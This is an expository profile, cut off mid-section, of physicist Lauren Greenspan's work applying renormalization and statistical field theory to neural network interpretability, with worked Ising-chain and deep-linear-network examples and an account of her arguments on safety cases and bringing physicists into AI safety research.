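# Lauren Greenspan on physics, renormalization and the interpretation of neural networks

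## Who Lauren Greenspan is, and what renormalization means

Lauren Greenspan is a theoretical physicist who works on AI safety at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation formerly named PIBBSS. She studies how to interpret neural networks, the layered systems of arithmetic behind modern AI. A training procedure adjusts a network's huge number of parameters until the outputs are good, and people have to work out afterwards what the parameters do. Any account short enough to read must leave nearly all of them out. Greenspan wants to know when that is safe, which depends on how much the omitted detail could change the behaviour that the account explains. She thinks physicists already have a good way of asking this, called renormalization, and much of her writing since 2025 tries to apply it to networks.

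Greenspan trained in theoretical particle physics. She was a doctoral student at the Centro de Física do Porto, in Portugal, from January 2013 to May 2017, under Miguel Costa and João Penedones. Her thesis project, *Deformed Geometries and the Gauge/Gravity duality*, concerned a conjecture that certain theories of strongly interacting particles are equivalent to theories of gravity in a space with one more dimension. The particle theory is often too hard to solve, while the gravity theory may reduce to a black hole, which is easier. Costa, Greenspan and colleagues (2014), in *Thermodynamics of the BMN matrix model at strong coupling*, used this approach to study a quantum system built from large matrices. They computed the matching black hole numerically at lower and lower temperatures until its free energy crossed zero, the point at which the system changes phase. The transition temperature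 is about 0.106 in units of the model's mass parameter, which other physicists could check by simulating the matrices directly. Costa, Greenspan and colleagues (2017), in *Polarised Black Holes in ABJM*, studied black holes in an electric field and found a maximum field strength, beyond which their solutions do not exist.

By 2022 she was at New York University and was writing about physicists as well as physics. In *Holography, Application, and String Theory's Changing Nature*, Greenspan (2022) examined how string theorists applied the gauge/gravity duality to other fields. She found that those who applied it to the strong nuclear force could keep most of string theory's goals and standards of evidence, while those who applied it to superconductors had to give up more. She borrowed the historians' idea of a "trading zone", where two scientific communities exchange tools without sharing all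 their beliefs, and used it again in her later comments on how AI safety should organise its research.

That interest suited PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), which began in 2021. In the Alignment Forum's entry *PIBBSS*, co-founder Nora Ammann described its aim as bringing knowledge into AI alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature. It is best known for a three-month fellowship that pairs researchers from such fields with AI safety mentors. By the time it advertised its summer 2026 places, the organisation had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. The fellowship kept the old name, and PIBBSS reported more than 73 alumni in mid-2026. PrincInt also has an in-house research division, PIRAMID, which uses statistical physics to study how networks learn and represent things. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* says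 the division exists because alignment will need more than persuasive explanations made up case by case.

### What there is to interpret

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internals. For each input, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers hope to find meaningful parts, called features, in these lists. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that "feature" can mean either a property of the data that a network could learn, such as "this text is in French", or the component inside the network that represents that property.

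Single neurons make poor features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for getting around this. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each list of activations x as a weighted sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

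in which nearly all the weights f are zero. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the use of many non-zero weights. If it goes well, each direction that remains in use for a given input corresponds to something a person can name.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and that choice affects which features appear. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with one feature for "scientist", which a larger dictionary splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A low reconstruction error doesn't establish which of these features are the network's own, and it doesn't limit what the unreconstructed remainder might do. Problems like this lead Greenspan back to physics, where researchers also describe the same object differently at different magnifications and have rules for getting from one description to the next.

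### Renormalization on a chain of magnets

Physicists first used renormalization in the 1940s to fix calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles. These calculations gave infinite answers for quantities such as the electron's mass, and physicists cancelled the infinities by adding extra terms by hand. Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson later better explained why such methods work. A theory's parameters depend on the scale at which they are measured. For instance, the electron's electric charge is stronger when measured at very short distances than at ordinary ones. Renormalization became a family of methods for tracking such changes.

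Greenspan and colleagues divide a renormalization step into two parts. The first, coarse-graining, removes variables finer than a chosen resolution by summing or averaging over them. The second, rescaling, re-expresses what is left so that the new description still gives the right values for large-scale measurements. As the step is repeated, the parameters of the theory trace out a path called the renormalization group (RG) flow.

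A chain of tiny magnets shows all of this with school algebra. Picture a long row of atoms, each with a spin s that points up (+1) or down (−1). Only neighbours interact, and a pair that points the same way has less energy than a pair that does not. The probability of any pattern of spins is proportional to

exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)]

where the coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. A cold chain has a large K and a hot chain a small one. This is the Ising model in one dimension.

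Now remove every second spin, starting with s₂. Its effect on its neighbours has to survive, so one adds up the contributions of its two possible states while holding s₁ and s₃ fixed. If s₁ and s₃ point the same way, the total is e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ, which is 2 cosh(2K). If they point opposite ways, their influences on s₂ cancel and the total is just 2. With s₂ gone, then, s₁ and s₃ favour alignment by a factor of cosh(2K). A direct coupling K′ between them would favour alignment by a factor of e raised to the power 2K′. Setting the two factors equal gives

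K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K).

So much for coarse-graining. The surviving spins sit two old spacings apart, and rescaling here means taking that distance as the new unit of length. What comes out is a chain of exactly the same kind with a different coupling, so the formula applies again, and again. Starting from K = 1:

| Steps taken | Distance between neighbours, in original spacings | Coupling K | Chance that neighbours agree |
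|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 50.6% |

Adjacent atoms in this chain agree most of the time, but atoms sixteen places apart agree only about half the time. Someone who could see only every sixteenth atom would describe the material, almost correctly, as a row of independent coin flips. The calculation is exact, so the percentages in the last column are the ones the original chain gives at those distances.

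Cooling the chain only delays this. When K is large, each step lowers it by about 0.35 (half the natural logarithm of 2), so a chain that starts at K = 10 takes about 28 steps to lose its order. Each step doubles the distance, so aligned stretches can run to a few hundred million atoms. Because they still end, a one-dimensional chain of this kind is never a true magnet above absolute zero. The flow shows this without anyone calculating the behaviour of hundreds of millions of spins at once.

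### The vocabulary, read off the chain

The cutoff is the scale below which a description ignores detail. In the chain, it is the distance between neighbouring spins, and it doubles at every step. Each row of the table is an effective theory, a description that is accurate at its own scale and leaves out finer detail. The chain with K = 0.35 describes every fourth atom fully and correctly but omits the three atoms in between.

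Greenspan and colleagues point out that a cutoff can also mark the limit of what physicists know, as it does in the Standard Model of particle physics. Physicists expect to need a new theory past that cutoff, whereas the finer theory of the chain is available but not needed. Someone who stops at some level of detail when interpreting a network could be in either position, and it would be good to know which.

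A fixed point is a theory that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged. The chain has two. At K = 0 the spins are independent, and they remain independent when half are removed. At infinite K, which is absolute zero, all the spins point the same way, and removing half doesn't change that either. Close to K = 0 the formula reduces to K′ ≈ K², so a small coupling shrinks with each step, as in the drop from 0.11 to 0.013. Physicists call a parameter irrelevant when its influence shrinks under coarse-graining, and relevant when its influence grows. Temperature is relevant close to absolute zero, because even a small temperature grows with each step until it destroys the order.

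A second test adds a weak magnetic field that favours "up" by a small amount h at every site. The same sum over alternate spins gives a new field of h(1 + tanh 2K). At K = 1 the field nearly doubles in one step, because neighbouring spins mostly move together and the field acts on them as a block. At K = 0 the field doesn't change, and physicists call such a parameter marginal. The same field is therefore relevant at one end of the flow and marginal at the other. The technical term "irrelevant" can mislead, because the coupling K makes a great difference to two adjacent atoms and stops mattering only at large enough scales. Greenspan and colleagues stress this point for networks too, where a feature might be relevant at one scale, or for one kind of behaviour, and irrelevant for another.

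The chain is easier to coarse-grain than most systems. If one removes spins in the same way from a two-dimensional grid, the remaining spins no longer interact only with their neighbours. New couplings appear between distant spins, and one parameter is no longer enough to describe the system. One can drop the long-range couplings, but Greenspan and colleagues note that the coarse-graining then no longer preserves the measurable quantities exactly. Physicists often avoid this problem by coarse-graining differently. Some schemes average over blocks of spins, and others, which suit particle physics better, remove the components of a field that vary fastest in space. The choice of scheme matters because a valid sum over the wrong variables can leave a description that is less useful than the original.

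### Universality

Unlike the chain, the Ising model on a square grid has a critical coupling, at K ≈ 0.44. Below it the flow runs to independent spins, as in the chain, while above it the flow runs to full order and the material is a magnet. Exactly at the critical value, there are patches of aligned spins of every size, with smaller patches inside them, and coarse-graining leaves the picture statistically the same. The flow then ends at a third fixed point, which describes the phase transition.

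The three-dimensional version also has a transition of this kind, and it describes fluids as well as magnets. We can divide a container of fluid into small cells and call a cell "up" if it holds a molecule and "down" if it is empty. Molecules attract one another, so filled cells tend to be next to other filled cells, just as spins tend to align with their neighbours. A liquid is then mostly "up" and a vapour mostly "down". As a sealed vessel containing both heats up, their densities get closer, and they become equal at the critical point (about 31 °C for carbon dioxide, at the right pressure). Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density is proportional to (T_c − T) raised to the power 0.326. The magnetisation of a magnet whose spins all lie along one axis falls to zero with the same exponent.

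Carbon dioxide and a crystal of magnetic atoms have almost nothing in common up close. The shapes of the molecules and the details of the forces affect where the critical temperature lies, but they are irrelevant, in the technical sense, to how the system behaves near it, so both materials flow to the same fixed point. Physicists use the term universality for the fact that systems with different fine details can share large-scale behaviour.

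This idea is attractive to anyone trying to interpret a network with billions of parameters. If one could prove that most of them were irrelevant to some behaviour, an interpretation of that behaviour could safely leave them out. But Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks should have fixed points like these. Networks also lack an obvious measure of scale like the distance between atoms in the chain.

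The writings that develop the idea are these:

- **2024–2025:** posts on what physics can offer AI safety and on how scientists from different fields come to work together.
- **January 2025:** *Renormalization Redux*, written with Dmitry Vaintrob, a colleague at PIBBSS, on treating a neural network as a field theory.
- **31 March 2025:** a research programme that Greenspan (2025), in *Opportunity Space*, introduced with a longer roadmap, after developing it with Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira.
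- **February 2026:** *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, in which Greenspan and eleven co-authors turned the programme into a full paper, with separate accounts of the coarse-graining a network does itself and the coarse-graining an interpreter applies to it.

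## Her case for a physics of AI, and for bringing physicists into AI safety

Before Greenspan proposed applying renormalization to neural networks, she argued more generally that physicists' ways of working could help people understand AI. She made most of this argument in *Is AI Physical?*, a post of 14 January 2025 that she wrote as background to her field-theory series with Vaintrob. The post, which contains no mathematics, is about how scientists decide that an explanation is good. Greenspan thinks physicists are stricter about this than machine-learning researchers are.

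### What good performance leaves open

She starts from a position paper, *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, on how the two fields' standards differ. In machine learning, the data are treated as all that exists, and a model that performs well counts as a true description of them. Physicists care about both good predictions and the hidden structure that produces them. That structure has to fit the data and agree with their other theories and with experiments on other things.

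Her example is the motion of the planets. Ptolemy had them move on circles, called epicycles, whose centres moved on other circles, while Kepler had them move on ellipses around the Sun. Greenspan writes that the two schemes predict the planets' positions equally well. Kepler's tables were much more accurate than Ptolemy's, but her point holds, because an astronomer who keeps adding circles can match any repeating path, even a square one, as closely as they like. Nobody could have learned from the fit to the planets alone that Newton's law of gravity requires Kepler's ellipses, or that the same law covers tides, comets and falling apples.

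Something similar can happen with a neural network. Two people might explain it in terms of different features and predict its outputs equally well on every input they try. They could still disagree about an input that nobody has tried, which is where a safety researcher most needs an answer. Greenspan notes that machine learning has no good way to choose between hidden models that fit the data equally well. (She also tells readers not to press the analogy too hard, given how much physics itself changed between Ptolemy and Newton.)

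Physicists do have ways to choose, and she picks out causality, universality and consistency. She uses causality to mean an account of what causes what, with limits on what the causes could have been. For example, no influence travels faster than light, so nothing that happened on the Sun in the last eight minutes can have caused anything on Earth now. Her example of universality is the Ising model, which applies to both magnets and fluids. Consistency means that theories must agree where they overlap. General relativity must give Newton's answers where gravity is weak, and string theory must reduce to general relativity in the right limit.

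AI research falls well short of these standards. Greenspan describes it as in an empirical phase, in which researchers collect regularities but have little theory to derive them from. Scaling laws, among the best known of these regularities, are formulas that predict how a network's performance improves with its size, training data and computing power. Researchers don't know which of these laws are universal, and they can't explain what causes some abilities to appear only at certain sizes.

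She most misses having limits, extreme cases that are simple enough to solve and that any general theory has to get right. The chain of magnets has two, infinite temperature and absolute zero. If a proposed formula for the chain's coupling turned independent spins into aligned ones, physicists would know it was wrong without doing an experiment. People who propose interpretations of neural networks seldom have a check like that.

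AI researchers might also use physics to learn what they cannot know. Physicists have "no-go theorems", proofs that no theory of a certain kind can do a certain thing, and Greenspan suggests that intelligent systems have similar limits. She writes that nobody can list every way in which an AI agent might interact with the world, because small differences at the start grow into large ones later. That would be a serious problem for any safety argument that relied on a complete list of dangers, though she doesn't prove a no-go theorem about AI agents.

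She then asks whether physics simply *is* interpretability, and nearly answers yes. Vaintrob had written that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Greenspan thinks physicists are good at finding a scale that is neither too coarse to be useful nor too fine to follow. She adds that interpretability is more subjective than physics, because its features have to mean something to a person. Others who apply physics to AI keep the two subjects separate. *What's the difference*, a 2026 blog post, distinguishes the physics of AI from interpretability and identifies publication culture, rather than the difficulty of the subject, as the field's main obstacle.

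### Her doubts

Greenspan is wary of much of this herself. She says theorists overvalue simplicity and tend to see everything as a Gaussian, or bell curve. A Gaussian is convenient because its average and spread determine everything else about it. It also makes extreme values very rare, with only about a one in a billion chance of landing six standard deviations above the average. Data from the web may contain extremes more often than that, and a theory that leaves them out is poorly suited to predicting rare failures.

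She also doubts that the virtues of physics will carry over to AI. AI may be "alien" enough that physicists' techniques help only in isolated cases, with no general theory to connect them. Where a technique does help, the useful part may be theoretical computer science, and then calling it physics adds nothing.

Greenspan asks whether physicists' intuitions work only because there is so much physics behind them. I think this is her hardest question for anyone who hopes to apply those intuitions to AI. Physicists, she says, have a feel for when the number three counts as large. Theorists of the strong nuclear force, which has three kinds of charge, routinely work out what would happen if there were infinitely many, then treat the difference from the real world as a small correction. They can check the results against decades of experiments and simulations, whereas a physicist who makes a similar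 leap about a neural network has much less to check it against.

AI safety has no settled way of doing research, and Greenspan thinks it would be dangerous to let any one discipline define good science for it this early. She would prefer an open-minded field, perhaps "even anarchistic", to one that adopts physicists' taste in research wholesale.

A reader of the post suggested a comparison with neuroscience, where physicists have worked for much longer than on AI. The reader cited models of nerve cells as electric circuits, theories of how oscillating neurons synchronize, and Ising models of neurons acting together. This work has been productive but has not yielded a grand theory of cognition. The reader expected AI to be easier because researchers can see every weight in a network and intervene on any part of it, which nobody can do with a brain.

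Greenspan replied that physics has no single continuous picture either. She compared it to a mosaic in which each theory is a tile that holds in its own regime, and the tiles fit together well enough to show the universe from a distance. She would like a similar mosaic for neuroscience and AI but suspects it may be harder to make. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) goes further and hopes for one unified science drawn from physics, neuroscience and AI. So far, the record the reader described fits the mosaic better.

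### A safety case as common ground

If no one discipline should set the standards, people from several have to work together, and they may not agree on what counts as a result. Greenspan had already discussed this in autumn 2024 in *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, which she wrote with Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira. The three made up PIBBSS's horizon-scanning team. Vaintrob wrote in *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo* (2025) that the team reviewed basic research relevant to alignment and scouted for talent.

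They divide AI safety into applied and basic research, though they call the division a useful fiction. Applied researchers solve immediate problems, often by testing models from the outside, through their inputs and outputs. Companies and governments pay for this work because it gives quick answers. Basic researchers want to know how the systems work, and the team argues that without basic research, nobody can make a strong case that a powerful AI system is safe.

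Engineers call such an argument a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The team takes the nuclear industry as its model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designers of a new reactor to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years of operation. It also publishes a guide to the calculation, which covers acceptable methods, permitted assumptions and how to handle uncertainty.

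Part of the calculation is an event tree, which follows an accident step by step. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump then fails one time in 100, and the backup pump fails one time in 50. Multiplying these gives core damage by this route about once in five million years. The engineers do the same for every other route they can identify and add up the results. But if a single flood could knock out both pumps, the two failures aren't independent and the multiplication is wrong. Engineers know to look for this because they understand pumps, water and reactors.

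Nobody can draw a tree like that for an advanced AI system, let alone fill in the numbers. The team compares the present situation to estimating the risk of a reactor without knowing any nuclear physics, and says outright that a sound safety case for a highly capable, high-risk system is not yet possible. Legislators have the same trouble. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" about their models, with little indication of what would count as one. (The governor vetoed it for other reasons.)

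The comparison slightly overstates the role of basic science. Physicists had understood fission for decades before engineers produced the first full risk assessment of this kind, in 1975. Many of its failure rates came from records of ordinary parts in use. AI safety will probably need similar records as well as theory.

The team also plans to use the safety case to give people from different fields something to work on together. Greenspan drew here on the idea of "trading zones", which she had used in her earlier work on string theorists. The historian Peter Galison developed the idea, and one of his examples is the wartime collaboration between physicists and radio engineers on transmitters. The physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electrodynamics, the engineers saw it as a design problem about inputs and outputs, and the government saw it as a way to win the war. Sociologists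 use the term "boundary object" for something that different groups can all work on even though each understands it differently. Some of the engineers' input-output thinking later influenced the physicists' work on quantum electrodynamics.

A safety case for AI could work in the same way. Applied researchers would assemble it, basic researchers would study any gaps they found in it, and governments would want a standard to write into law. The team admits that scholars devised the idea of trading zones to describe past collaborations, and that using it as a plan is unorthodox. It also leaves the contents of the safety cases for later.

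Safety cases have since caught on. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, described how the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that researchers can tackle in parallel, by proof or by experiment. This is close to what Greenspan and her colleagues had in mind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats safety cases as the approach that frontier AI developers have adopted, but criticises how the field understands them and looks for better methods in established safety engineering, which is, like physics, a field outside AI.

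Physicists may be among the hardest researchers to bring in, though. The PIBBSS team sorts basic research by whether applied researchers can see its relevance and whether it is aimed at safety. Much research on the internals of networks meets both criteria, while work in physics and neuroscience usually meets neither. A physicist might never hear of AI safety, or might enter the field with a poor idea of what it needs and end up making AI more capable instead of safer. Someone therefore has to find these people and give them direction.

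### Starting small and ending with a CERN

When a reader of the safety-case post asked about "big science", Greenspan answered with another post, *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, on 7 January 2025. The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term in 1961 for research that takes enormous resources and many people. A government may set the goal and gather the talent, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb, or scientists may join forces to ask governments for an instrument that no single group can afford. Greenspan's main example of the second kind is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

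She wants AI safety to follow the model of CERN, with scientists in the lead, but expects that it won't. A serious accident or rivalry between countries could lead a government to take charge, and an engineering breakthrough could let the large AI companies set the goals for everyone. She thinks only a breakthrough in basic science is likely to put scientists in the lead. She worries that a project run from above needs a narrow goal, when nobody has foreseen some of the dangers of AI. By the time people notice that the goal was wrong, it might be too late to change it. She accepts that a government can do this well, and cites the UK's institute, which has clear safety aims but still leaves room for pure research.

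Her alternative begins with small collaborations. Each pairs one discipline with people who work on safety, and may address something as limited as a single assumption in a safety case. As the collaborations multiply, they link up and begin to share a language, until they are large enough to win government support for a common laboratory. Greenspan uses physics as a metaphor for this process, describing the growth as coarse-graining and, in a reply to a comment, comparing the last step to a phase transition. She doesn't estimate how many collaborations it would take.

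At a "CERN for AI", researchers would apply to run experiments, and the laboratory would vet these for relevance to safety. It would need access to some of AI companies' models and data. Greenspan thinks the companies would gain enough from outside research to agree. This seems optimistic, as the same post describes growing secrecy around their work.

In an appendix that she calls "off the cuff", she answers some other objections:

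- **AI is not science.** Many physicists said something like this when John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Greenspan agrees that physics and AI are different cultures. Her answer is that physicists could study AI by their own standards, without leaving their departments.
- **Basic science takes too long.** She replies that shared data and computing would save duplicated effort, and that temporary organisations with a single focus could speed up the most promising work. She gives no estimate of the time saved. AI may change the answer: at a workshop that PrincInt held in April 2026, Pierfrancesco Beneventano of MIT presented a team of AI agents that proposes, derives and verifies new theory.
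- **It would not be secure.** Greenspan suggests different levels of access for different researchers, as a compromise between total secrecy and open release.
- **It would not be safety research.** She answers that understanding a thing lets people "reliably build and control it", so a science of AI run in this way is already a science of AI safety.

The last answer is the weakest, because people who understand AI better can also build more powerful AI, as she and her colleagues had warned a few months before. A laboratory that vetted experiments would help, but how much it helped would depend largely on who did the vetting.

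Scientists can also block one another's projects. Greenspan recalls the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator. In the 1990s, leading physicists who studied solids and liquids told Congress that the collider would deprive their own field of funding. She says their testimony persuaded the government to cancel it, although its rising cost probably contributed too. A CERN for AI would have to compete for funds in the same way.

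### Recruiting the physicists

On 31 March 2025, PIBBSS invited researchers to apply by 27 April to work on renormalization for AI safety, with Greenspan and Vaintrob as programme leads. It offered $5,000 to $10,000 a month, depending on experience, plus computing funds and engineering help. Projects could run for a few months, enough for one paper, or for up to a year. Successful applicants would meet the programme leads at least once a week and join a reading group to learn about AI safety more broadly.

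PIBBSS wanted experts in subjects such as quantum field theory and statistical mechanics, but would also take AI safety researchers and pair them with people who knew the physics. It would not support proposals that put progress in physics ahead of AI safety, or that gave no concrete reason why their methods would help.

The safety-case post gave computational mechanics, a branch of physics that deals with prediction and hidden structure, as an example of work whose relevance to AI was once obscure. Earlier PIBBSS affiliates showed how to apply it to neural networks and founded a research organisation, Simplex, to continue the work. PIBBSS told applicants it would be very excited to see this happen again.

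That July, from the 25th to the 27th, Apart Research, which organises research competitions, ran a weekend hackathon with PIBBSS and Timaeus, a group that studies how networks develop during training. Anyone could take part remotely, and prizes totalled $2,000. Experienced participants could run experiments, while newcomers could write a proposal, or a review connecting an idea from physics with one from AI. Topics ranged from interpretability to mathematical limits on what an AI system might do.

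The announcement, *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, repeats many of Greenspan's doubts in its instructions. It lists traps such as trusting a Gaussian approximation or a toy model where it no longer holds. Another trap is assuming that "universality" and "causality", two of the three virtues she had praised in January, mean the same thing in AI as in physics.

PrincInt started its research division, PIRAMID, in 2026. Over the previous year and a half, it had hired affiliates to test possible directions, and several became leaders of the new division. PIRAMID has three teams, modelled loosely on how physicists divide their work. Vaintrob leads the team on learning theory. Andrew Mack's team builds interpretability tools, and Ari Brill's makes artificial datasets whose structure is known in advance, so that researchers can check both the theories and the tools. Greenspan leads none of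 the teams. Vaintrob and Mack had been mentors at the hackathon, and Brill, a former astrophysicist, had signed the announcement. The UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving provided the funding. In a later progress report, PIRAMID's researchers still described themselves as a small team.

The April 2026 workshop, PrincInt's second on statistical physics and AI safety, gives some idea of how trading works in practice. Physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers attended, and the organisers mixed the topics so that people had to listen to work outside their own field. Gaia Grosso, for instance, presented a method from particle physics for finding rare signals in experimental data. Her group now uses it to look for unusual internal states in language models.

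The organiser's account, PrincInt's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, acknowledges several problems with the workshop. Many of the academics had only a partial idea of what AI safety research includes. There were too many talks, and many discussion sessions turned into seminars because the organiser had not made each participant's role clear. Even so, the unplanned conversations brought out confusions that nobody could have predicted, and many attendees said they wanted to collaborate or move into the area. That interest is still far from the joint results that Greenspan's plan needs. PrincInt planned the next workshop for Europe or the UK in the autumn, with far fewer talks.

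## Treating a neural network as a field theory

On 18 January 2025, four days after *Is AI Physical?*, Greenspan and Vaintrob published *Renormalization Redux*, which proposes using quantum field theory to interpret neural networks. When a reader asked whether they expected quantum effects to matter, they replied that they meant statistical field theory, which applies much of the same mathematics to large random systems such as the chain of magnets. They had picked the better-known name so that more people would recognise it. The name may also have put some people off, since another reader admitted to once dismissing "QFT for deep learning" on sight.

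A field assigns a number to every point in some space, as a weather map assigns a temperature to every place. A neural network with one output is a field in this sense, because it assigns a number to every possible input. Before training, its weights are random, so the function it computes is a random field, which physicists have long studied. Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, calls the language of field theory unavoidable in this subject. Working out which functions are likely is difficult, and physicists usually start with the one case where it is easy.

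### Endlessly wide networks

A neuron adds up the signals from the N neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by its own random weight, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. When N is large, the total is a sum of many small random contributions, so it follows a Gaussian distribution almost regardless of how the individual contributions are distributed. (Programmers usually give the weights a variance of about 1/N so that the total doesn't grow with N.) Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) apply this argument layer by layer in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* and find that the output is Gaussian too. Neurons in the same layer are also independent of each other. Physicists call a theory like this free, or non-interacting.

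A function K(x, x′), called the kernel, completely determines a free theory. It gives the product of the network's outputs on two inputs x and x′, averaged over all random choices of the weights. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of free theory a neural network Gaussian process. Ringel and colleagues point out that practical networks rarely reach this limit, but still find it a useful starting point.

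Training brings in a second kernel. Gradient descent nudges every weight to reduce the error on a training example x′, and the same nudge changes the output on any other input x. The size of that side effect is proportional to

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

where f is the output and the sum runs over all the weights θ. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In an ordinary network it changes as the weights move. In the NTK version of the infinite-width limit there are so many weights that each has to move only a vanishingly small distance to fit the data, and Θ keeps its initial value throughout. Training then becomes a linear problem that anyone with the kernel can solve exactly.

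Unfortunately, the hidden layers' responses to each input don't change during training either, so the network fits the data by recombining the random features it started with. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, count this as a failure of the theory to match practice, because real deep networks do learn representations. It is even worse for interpretability, since such a network has no learned features to find. Other ways of scaling the weights and the learning rate do allow an infinitely wide network to learn features. Greenspan and Vaintrob complain that researchers use several names for limits that are not all the same, and so misunderstand one another.

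### What finite width adds

The neurons in a real layer are not quite independent, because they all take their inputs from the same previous layer. If that layer is unusually active, every neuron in the next one tends to receive a larger signal. Physicists would call this dependence an interaction. Roberts and Yaida, whose book grew out of research with Boris Hanin, calculate its size for a deep linear network, a simplified case in which neurons only add up their inputs and pass on the total.

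Suppose every layer has n neurons and the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. This is the critical initialisation, at which the average squared signal stays the same from layer to layer. If the variance were 10% higher, the average squared signal would grow 117-fold over 50 layers, and if it were 10% lower, it would shrink to about half a percent of its initial value.

Now let S be the average of the squared activations in one layer. Once S is known, the neurons in the next layer are independent Gaussians with variance S. The average of their squares is therefore S multiplied by a random factor, with mean 1 and variance 2/n. The mean of the factor's square is its variance plus the square of its mean, which is 1 + 2/n. Each layer contributes a fresh factor, and by layer L there have been L − 1 of them. For two different neurons in that layer, with activations z₁ and z₂, this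 gives

⟨z₁²z₂²⟩ / (⟨z₁²⟩⟨z₂²⟩) − 1 = (1 + 2/n)^(L−1) − 1

where the angle brackets mean an average over random networks. Independent neurons would give zero, so the right-hand side measures how far the network is from the free theory.

| Width n | Depth L | Depth divided by width | Non-Gaussian part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 51 | 0.51 | 1.69 |
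| 1,000 | 501 | 0.50 | 1.72 |

A network ten times wider can be about ten times deeper before it departs from the free theory by the same amount, so width alone doesn't determine whether a network is nearly Gaussian. Roberts and Yaida find that the ratio of depth to width plays the same role in nonlinear networks at critical initialisation. When the ratio is small but not zero, they can start from the Gaussian answer and add corrections, and the first correction is enough to restore feature learning. As the ratio approaches 1, the method breaks down because signals explode in some random networks and die out in others. Jefferson (2025), in *NN/QFT correspondence*, builds the field theory explicitly for feedforward and recurrent networks at initialisation, and also computes the finite-width effects in powers of depth over width.

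Greenspan and Vaintrob hope that the ratio of depth to width is small enough in real networks for one or two corrections to suffice. The ratio is often small, as in OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, giving a ratio of about 0.008. But the ratio mostly indicates how large the corrections are at the start of training. Long training on human language can organise the weights in ways that no random network would show, so a small ratio doesn't guarantee that the corrections stay small.

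### Which way the flow runs

An input can affect a network's output by an enormous number of routes through the network's features, many of which cancel out. Greenspan and Vaintrob compare these routes to Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to list the ways particles might interact during an experiment. They want renormalization to remove the routes that make no difference at a given scale. They also hope it would reveal missing routes. Physicists needed an extra field, the Higgs, to make the Standard Model give finite answers, and a gap in an interpretation might similarly show that the interpretation lacks an important feature.

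All of this requires knowing what "scale" means in a network, and the two main bodies of work they review define it differently.

Roberts and Yaida run the renormalization flow from layer to layer. They average over the possible activations of the first layer to describe the second, then average over the second to describe the third, and so on to the output. This closely follows how physicists remove the fastest-varying parts of a field first. The interaction calculated above grows with each step, which makes it relevant in the technical sense, so deeper networks are further from the free theory. Greenspan and Vaintrob compare this to an image network in which curve detectors combine into cat detectors, but the comparison is only a heuristic, because a random network has neither.

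The physicists James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner run the flow along a scale of the input data instead. In *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020), they restrict the theory to inputs below some maximum size. They then work out how the interaction strengths must change with that maximum to keep the predicted correlations between outputs the same, and test the flow on networks with a single hidden layer. Greenspan and Vaintrob give the example of a set of images with a limited range of brightness, where the function a network learns should need no finer resolution than the images have.

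Another candidate is the spread of the random weights, which Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary change to produce a flow in *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence*. Greenspan and Vaintrob count at least three scales that matter (width, depth and something in the data) but are not sure how the three are related. They also don't know whether to think of a network's fields as particles in a detector or spins on a lattice, or what it would mean for two parts of a network to be close together. In the chain of magnets, the answers to these basic questions were obvious before the calculation began.

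### Tests on handwritten digits

For experimental support, the authors cite work by David Berman and his colleagues on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two of the group's papers are relevant.

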